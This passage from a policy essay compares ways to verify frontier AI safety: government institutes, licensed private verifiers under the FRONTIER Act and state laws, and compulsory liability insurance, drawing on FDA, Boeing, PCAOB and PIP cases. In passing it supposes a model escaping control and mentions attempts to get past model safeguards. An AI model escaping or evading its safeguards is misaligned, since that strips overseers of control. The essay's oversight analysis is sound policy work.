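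CAISI has had a much worse year. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became its director in April and lost the job after four days. He had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take it. White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this. Some observers think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more money,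 but such contact also makes it easier for his staff to soften a finding before anyone else sees it.

Burns had done what a good conflict-of-interest rule would require, but that did not save him. Public testers can hardly avoid hiring from developers. Hatheway notes that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector, where the pay is far higher, and UK AISI advertises that it has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of these recruits will want to go back. A law could at least give the director a fixed term, let the institute publish without a minister's consent, and bar staff from working on a former employer's models for a year.

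British testers sometimes deliver bad news. On November 30, 2026, UK AISI published a letter warning the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and might not work on much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter. But Burnham had asked the institute to publish it, and it supported the international agreement he was proposing. A critical report on a model that his government had just bought would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

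### Drug reviews against the clock

Companies cannot sell a new drug in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). No AI tester has this power. Until the 1990s, the FDA had too few reviewers, and patients often waited two years or more for a decision. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay a fee with each application, and the FDA aims to decide most applications by a deadline. After an initial screening period, the deadline is now usually ten months for a standard drug and six for a priority one.

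A drug company pays the FDA the same fee whether or not its drug is approved, and it can't choose its reviewers. In these respects the fees work like a pooled fund. But the law authorizing the fees expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates the next set of targets for review times with the industry before Congress renews it.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that FDA approvals bunched in the weeks before the review deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, 5.5 times the odds would mean a withdrawal rate of about 10% for drugs approved just before the deadline.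 This estimate is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.3 to 27.8, which in this example gives a withdrawal rate between 2.6% and 36%.

FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that they found no reliable link after correcting them. Carpenter and colleagues revised their data and maintained that the link held. In 2012, Carpenter and three other co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, which would explain some of the pattern. The evidence therefore suggests that deadlines contribute to safety problems, but it does not establish by how much.

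Faster reviews also helped patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the fee law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by bringing drugs to market sooner, and that drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The fees had paid for more reviewers, which speeds up reviews without making them less thorough. An AI tester could use extra money in the same way. Attaching a deadline to the money is riskier, especially if the tester can't extend it after finding something worrying on the last day. The FDA can at least refuse approval when it runs out of time, whereas UK AISI and CAISI have no power to block a release.

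### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify each new airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. It has never had enough specialists to examine every part itself. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX to the company, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. Fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees authorized to do this work.

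Boeing was in a hurry to answer Airbus, which had announced a more fuel-efficient rival in December 2010, and it launched the 737 MAX the following August. It promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. In 2016 Boeing let the software move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. A single faulty sensor could trigger it. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know how powerful MCAS had become when they agreed to leave it out of the training requirements. Faulty readings triggered it on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

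A House of Representatives committee reported that in Boeing's own 2016 survey of the employees who did the FAA's checking, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, although a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

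Delegation doesn't explain everything, because the FAA had full legal power to ground the planes sooner than it did. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. It grounded them only after regulators in China, the European Union and elsewhere, who had no national manufacturer to protect in this case, had done so.

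A government could easily repeat the FAA's mistake with AI, because it has few testers, the developers know the models best, and accepting the developer's own results saves time. The White House accord already leaves companies to hire their auditors, and the administration hasn't said how it will check that work. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve individual Boeing employees for these roles and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. A testing institute that relies on a developer's staff would need similar protections for those employees and enough experts of its own to repeat the most important tests.

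### Work that only a state can do

Some tests require knowledge that the law forbids private evaluators to have. Checking whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon requires knowing which of its answers are correct, and much of that information is secret. Anthropic therefore worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, to test its models and develop a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. Hacking tests based on software flaws that only intelligence agencies know about also require secret information, as does some work on biological weapons.

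Only a state can compel a developer to hand over a model or its training records, punish it for refusing, or order it to stop a release. A private evaluator could still supply the evidence for such an order. Governments can also agree, for example, to accept each other's tests or to warn each other when a model escapes.

Governments don't need to do most other testing themselves, since SecureBio, METR and Apollo already do it without classified information. A government institute could pay them for this work and keep its own staff for the classified tests and for checking the contractors' results.

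Classified tests are the hardest for the public to check, since the agency that runs them can withhold the questions, the scores and the reasons for its decision. Legislators with security clearances could read the full results. A close ally could also repeat the tests. Britain, for example, might do this for the United States, and would have less to lose if an American company's launch were delayed by a month.

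## Licensed private verifiers and compulsory insurance

A government that can't hire enough testers can license private ones. Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, calls this a regulatory market. She and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed it for AI in 2019. Congress and several states have since taken up the idea, but nearly every version lets the developer choose and pay the firm that checks it.

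### How a regulatory market works

The state sets a required outcome, such as that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon in fewer than one in 100,000 attempts. It doesn't prescribe how developers achieve this or how it is measured. Private firms propose their own methods, and the state licenses those whose methods seem good enough. Developers must then hire one of these independent verification organisations (IVOs), which compete to check the outcome better or more cheaply. If an IVO's clients fall short, the state withdraws the IVO's licence.

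*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a non-profit that has written model legislation for IVOs, describes a voluntary version. Companies that opt in get a mark that customers trust and more certainty about their legal position.

Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, add that a paid market would draw engineers and security specialists away from AI companies to work on checking them. They also say that no independent institution would have discovered the summer's break-ins if the companies had kept quiet. This is more convincing for Anthropic's incidents, which went unnoticed for months, than for the attack on Hugging Face, which the company's own security team spotted.

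The last step is difficult because the state can't judge an IVO by how often its clients cause a catastrophe. Suppose a strict IVO's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing one each year, and a lenient IVO's clients have a 0.5% chance. After ten years, the lenient IVO would still have a 95% chance of a clean record, compared with 99% for the strict one. The state can learn more from failures that happen often, such as successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards. For rare disasters, it has to judge the IVO's methods, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to avoid hiring.

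### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. CNBC reports that Fathom helped to draft it. The bill went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and has not become law.

Its duties increase with a developer's revenue and AI spending. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. This second review matters because a developer can fully comply with a weak framework.

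The IVO would have a legal right of access to the developer's unredacted records, systems and staff. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not bargain over a draft. The developer would have 14 days to say what it will fix, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether that is enough. If officials thought the developer had cut too much from the public version, the government would review the cuts within 30 days.

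These terms are much stronger than those OpenAI gave its embedded evaluators in November. They may still not help an employee who approaches an IVO unasked, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no protection for such employees, who do face a risk. CNBC reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, and that two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account.

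The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that an IVO found to pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO would have 72 hours after identifying the risk to notify the secretary. A provisional suspension order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding.

But the bill sets no minimum testing window, and an IVO would not have to examine each model before release. A developer that releases a model every two months could release two between reports. Verification under this bill would be closer to an inspection of the developer than of each model, although *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by an advocate of independent verification, calls the idea a "crash test" of the product.

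The safety standard is also loose. A developer passes if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $200 billion and might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of disaster at 1% would pass the developer, because the expected harm is $100 billion, but one that puts it at 3% would not. Nobody can yet measure this probability to within a factor of three, so a developer could choose an IVO with a favourable estimate even if every IVO were honest. The test also lets large benefits to customers justify large risks to everyone else.

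The bill's rule on losing a licence is better designed. The government must revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This gives the IVO a reason to document faults. But victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and only if they proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Small firms might refuse the work without some such protection, but it means a lenient IVO risks losing its licence and very little money.

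The commerce secretary would appoint a new under secretary for AI security to take charge. In the June draft that preceded the bill, the head of CAISI would have licensed the IVOs, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. Judging by CAISI's experience over the past year, neither post would be well protected from politics.

### Illinois, California and Connecticut

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the state's new AI safety law, SB 315, and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law covers developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor must have expertise in AI safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer must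 publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, Carahsoft notes. As with the lower tier of the federal bill, the audit mostly checks whether a company follows its own framework.

The California legislature's record, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, shows that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and that it became Chapter 179 of that year's laws. This contradicts AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law and AI also published, which describes the bill as having failed.

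Successive versions of the bill weakened the reward for certification. In the spring of 2025 the bill gave developers civil immunity for harm done by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later version replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides only that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. It requires a state agency to write criteria for IVOs by January 1, 2028, but no developer has to hire one. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

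Newsom signed AB 1405 the same day. It creates a public register of AI auditors and, from January 1, 2029, bars unregistered auditors from selling the audits it covers. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months afterwards, according to the successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The final rule is easier to comply with in a small field, but it lets an auditor start job talks the day after signing the report.

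Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) under a multiyear pilot. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully shield it from liability. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

Congress could override much of this. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new auditing, verification and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, and its sponsors name the Illinois law as one of its targets. OpenAI supports the IVO provision and prefers a national assessment requirement to separate state ones. A single national rule would be simpler to follow, and a developer would have only that rule to influence.

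### Voluntary terms, and what the law now requires

Under the EU's 2025 code of practice, developers of the most capable models should have those models evaluated by qualified, independent outsiders as well as by their own staff. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that the model is similarly safe to one already evaluated this way. It can also do so if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but its risk assessment must then account for the extra uncertainty. The first exception relies on the developer's own comparison of the two models, which an outsider ought to check.

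Companies choose whether to sign the code, and Meta refused. Signing makes it easier to show compliance with the AI Act. The act itself requires these developers to evaluate their models and reduce serious risks, but doesn't require them to hire outsiders.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it doesn't specify what the outside auditor should see, how long the audit should take or who should read the result.

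| | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the developer gains | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Compliance with the law | Under secretary, with a yearly review for Congress |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Compliance with the law | State officials receive the report |
| Connecticut pilot | Developer, from approved IVOs | Developer | Some help in court | Consumer-protection department |
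| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | Evidence a court may consider | Government Operations Agency |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Usually the developer | Easier proof of compliance | The AI Office reads the developer's report |
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Nothing in law | Not settled |

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier developer to let an outsider test or audit its models. Illinois will require an audit from 2028. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and New York will regulate them from January 2027, but neither state requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In the European Union, outside evaluation is voluntary unless the Commission orders it.

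### Referees the players can replace

In nearly every row of the table, the developer chooses and pays its own checker, which is the main complaint in the AI Frontiers essay. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". He thinks government oversight is the solution. The essay argues that a licence does not change the incentive.

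The studies of bond raters and emissions garages support the essay, and so does the Gujarat experiment, where auditors already needed a certificate. The bans on payment by result in the FRONTIER Act and SB 813 don't answer the objection, because a developer could still hire another firm next time, and nothing in the federal bill's section on IVOs prevents that.

Licensing can do more than it did in Gujarat if the state uses its licensing powers. The under secretary could order a fresh assessment at any time to test whether an IVO's findings can be reproduced, much like the repeat readings in the experiment. Whether this deters leniency depends on how often the under secretary would use the power, given a small staff and a minister who wants American AI to win.

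### Europe's device certifiers and the PIP implants

Europe has decades of experience with a similar system. A company that wants to sell a risky medical device there applies to a "notified body", usually a private firm, which a national authority has approved. The manufacturer chooses and pays this body. A certificate from any notified body lets the manufacturer sell the device throughout the European market, so it can look for a lenient one. In 2012 reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of an invented metal hip joint, modelled on one that had already been withdrawn, and found certifiers willing to help them get it approved.

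The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined the implants or the company's business records. The records could have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel. After reports of ruptures, French officials inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the fraud. By then roughly 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A court sent PIP's founder to prison for fraud.

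An inspector with no fee at stake might also have missed the fraud at PIP by following the same procedure as TÜV Rheinland. PIP's staff hid the evidence before each visit, and TÜV Rheinland said that it was a victim too. European law at the time did not generally require surprise visits or product tests, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2017. It did require a certifier to act on signs that something was wrong, and courts in France and Germany disagreed over whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

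Still, a certifier that competes for clients has little reason to do more than the rules demand, since a manufacturer can avoid a firm known for surprise visits. The American FDA, which did not have PIP as a client, is a suggestive comparison. It inspected PIP's factory in 2000, when the company wanted to sell a different, saline-filled implant in the United States, and sent a warning letter listing at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice.

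When the EU rewrote its medical device rules in 2017, it still let manufacturers pay the notified bodies that assess them. Notified bodies must now make a surprise visit at least once every five years and test samples. A manufacturer may not apply to two of them at once for the same device, and must tell a new one about any application it has withdrawn elsewhere. The last two rules are meant to stop manufacturers from shopping around for a lenient body, and would be easy to copy for AI. A developer could be required to tell the government and its new IVO why it dropped the old one, and the old IVO could give its own account.

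The stricter regime also led to longer queues, because too few firms qualified for the new licences at first. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for older devices to keep them from disappearing from hospitals. AI has even fewer qualified checkers. If the government licensed two IVOs and both were busy, it would have to delay the developers, relax its standards or do the work itself.

### An auditor of auditors

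Brundage and colleagues propose leaving auditing to private firms, overseen by a public-interest non-profit. This "auditor of auditors" would accredit the firms and could revoke their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They base the idea on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal.

The PCAOB inspects the largest accounting firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors read the files for some of a firm's audits and check whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion. The board publishes some of its findings, and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. In the 2023 inspections, 46% of the audits it examined lacked enough evidence for the opinion. The board deliberately picks riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower, but it shows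 that a lot of poor work can persist after two decades of supervision.

Inspection seems to help, even when the client chooses and pays the auditor. Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting researcher, compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with those in countries that refused to admit its inspectors. He reported in 2016 that the auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and disclosed more weaknesses in clients' controls. Countries that admit American inspectors may differ in other ways, but this is what one would expect if supervision makes auditors stricter.

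One advantage for such a body is that there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with thousands of listed companies, so inspectors could review every audit instead of a sample. They could read the unredacted report, question the auditors and repeat a few of the tests while the same version of the model was still available. They could also compare different IVOs' work, which no developer or customer can do.

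Withdrawing a licence would be harder in such a small field. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, four big accounting firms were left. In 2005, prosecutors established that one of them, KPMG, had sold illegal tax shelters. They settled for $456 million and did not bring charges that might have destroyed the firm, partly because they did not want only three big firms to remain. With three licensed IVOs, closing one would remove a third of the field. Smaller penalties would be easier to use, such as fines, a ban on new clients, or a published report identifying the engagement that went wrong.

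The inspectors can have conflicts of their own. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and used them and a contact still at the board to obtain confidential lists of the audits due for inspection. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. Inspectors are also vulnerable to politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the commission, although the Senate dropped the plan.

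The funding of the proposal's advocates also raises questions. Brundage runs an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. Its funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). It has also accepted donations from current non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. These ties don't make the proposal worse, but an oversight body would need stricter funding rules.

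### Putting the insurer's money at risk

The AI Frontiers essay instead recommends that the law require each frontier developer to carry liability insurance. Insurers would assess the danger because they would have to pay for mistakes. None of the bills and laws in the table includes such a requirement.

Compulsory insurance encourages testing through the premium. In the example of the two labs, a lab worth 300 skips its test because it can't lose more than it has. Suppose the law makes it insure the whole 1,000 of possible damage to outsiders. A fair premium is 100 for an untested model, which has a 10% chance of an accident, and 20 for a tested one. Testing now saves the lab 80 in premiums. It also saves 4 on average by making an accident that would cost the lab itself 50 less likely. The total saving of 84 is more than the 50 the lab loses by releasing second, so it tests. A smaller policy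 would also work if it covered more than 575.

An insurer's incentives also differ from an IVO's. An IVO that passes a dangerous model keeps its client and will probably never face a claim, whereas an insurer that wrongly prices an untested model as tested undercharges by 80. The insurer gains nothing from a fast release except an earlier premium, so it loses little by asking for another week of testing. If the law forbids release without cover, the insurer can block a release by refusing to insure it.

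LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI, also draws an analogy with fire insurance. Fireproofing a house protects the neighbours too, but the owner ignores that benefit and spends too little. An insurer that covers the whole street gains from the protection to every house. Similarly, an insurer of five developers would find it worthwhile to pay for a test method that helps each of them a little but that none would fund alone. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares compulsory AI cover with motor insurance, which guarantees victims some compensation and lets insurers reward careful drivers.

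This depends on the insurer being able to tell a tested model from an untested one. If it can't, it charges both labs the same premium, and testing saves them almost nothing. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as the most basic failure in the market. Insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. The paper notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such things.

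Insurers did better with steam boilers. In the nineteenth century the Hartford Steam Boiler company sent engineers to inspect the boilers it covered. But boilers exploded often enough for the engineers to learn what to look for, and their design did not change every few months. AI has more in common with cyber risk. Insurers would need expert verifiers, so insurance and IVOs are better seen as complements than as alternatives. Freedman and Hadfield expect verifiers to come first and insurers to follow. If the insurer rather than the developer then chose and paid the IVO, most of the referee problem would go away, because the insurer wants an accurate answer.

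A liability shield would undermine this. If California had kept the early version of SB 813, a certificate would have reduced what an insurer had to pay after an accident, whether or not the model was safer. The insurer would then have wanted its customers to get the easiest certificate available. Any law that lets a certificate help in court, including Connecticut's, creates the same problem to a lesser degree.

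### What insurers cannot price or pay

Insurers set premiums from past losses, and frontier AI has few. By the statistical rule of three, 60 model-years without a catastrophe would rule out only catastrophe rates above about 5% a year. The fair annual premium for a $10 billion policy could then be anything from almost nothing to $500 million. Insurers do cover rockets and nuclear plants based on engineering judgement, but a premium based mostly on guesswork will not change much if a developer tests a model for two more weeks.

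Many insurers would rather not cover AI at all. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some of their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject such requests quickly, so that companies know what their policies cover, and to insist on explicit AI cover when they buy from frontier developers. A general duty to insure would also have to specify which risks policies must cover. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, Merck's insurers refused to pay for about $1.4 billion of damage because they regarded the attack as an act of war. Merck fought them in court for years before they settled. An AI policy that excludes attacks by foreign states would be of little use if the main fear is that those states will misuse a model.

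Insurance also covers only what a court would make the developer pay. If victims can't prove which model harmed them, there will be no claim, and the premium will be low however much damage the model does.

Competition can distort insurance as well as developers' testing. Suppose an insurer with capital of 200 offers the untested lab its cover of 1,000 for a premium of 30, when the fair price is 100. Nine times in ten the insurer keeps the 30, and one time in ten it loses its 200 and goes bankrupt, so on average it makes 7. Careful insurers can't match that price. The lab couldn't pay for its accidents, and now its insurer can't either. AIG did something like this before 2008, when one of its units guaranteed mortgage investments without enough money to back the guarantees, and the American government had to rescue it with an initial $85 billion. Regulators prevent this by making insurers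 hold capital in proportion to their risks. For AI, those regulators would have to estimate the chance of a disaster themselves.

A bigger capital requirement cannot cover the largest losses. Under American nuclear law, private insurers cover the first $500 million for each plant. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, where the law caps liability. Making rivals pay for each other's accidents gives them a reason to inspect each other, and a similar pool could give AI developers the same reason. But Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at well over $100 billion, and a man-made pandemic could cost many times that.

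AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more money through catastrophe bonds, which regulators could make a condition of a developer's licence. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Because the fund already holds the money, the payout doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent. The market for catastrophe bonds, most of which cover storms and earthquakes, was worth more than $50 billion in 2025, so AI bonds could add a useful layer of cover. Investors would still need somebody to assess the model.

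However the coverage is layered, insurers don't bear losses above the top limit. An insurer whose policy stops at $16 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $20 billion or $2 trillion, and it may expect the government to pay the rest. It has good reason to demand tests for software that breaks into other companies' systems, but much less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help start a pandemic, so someone who considers the full loss has to require those.
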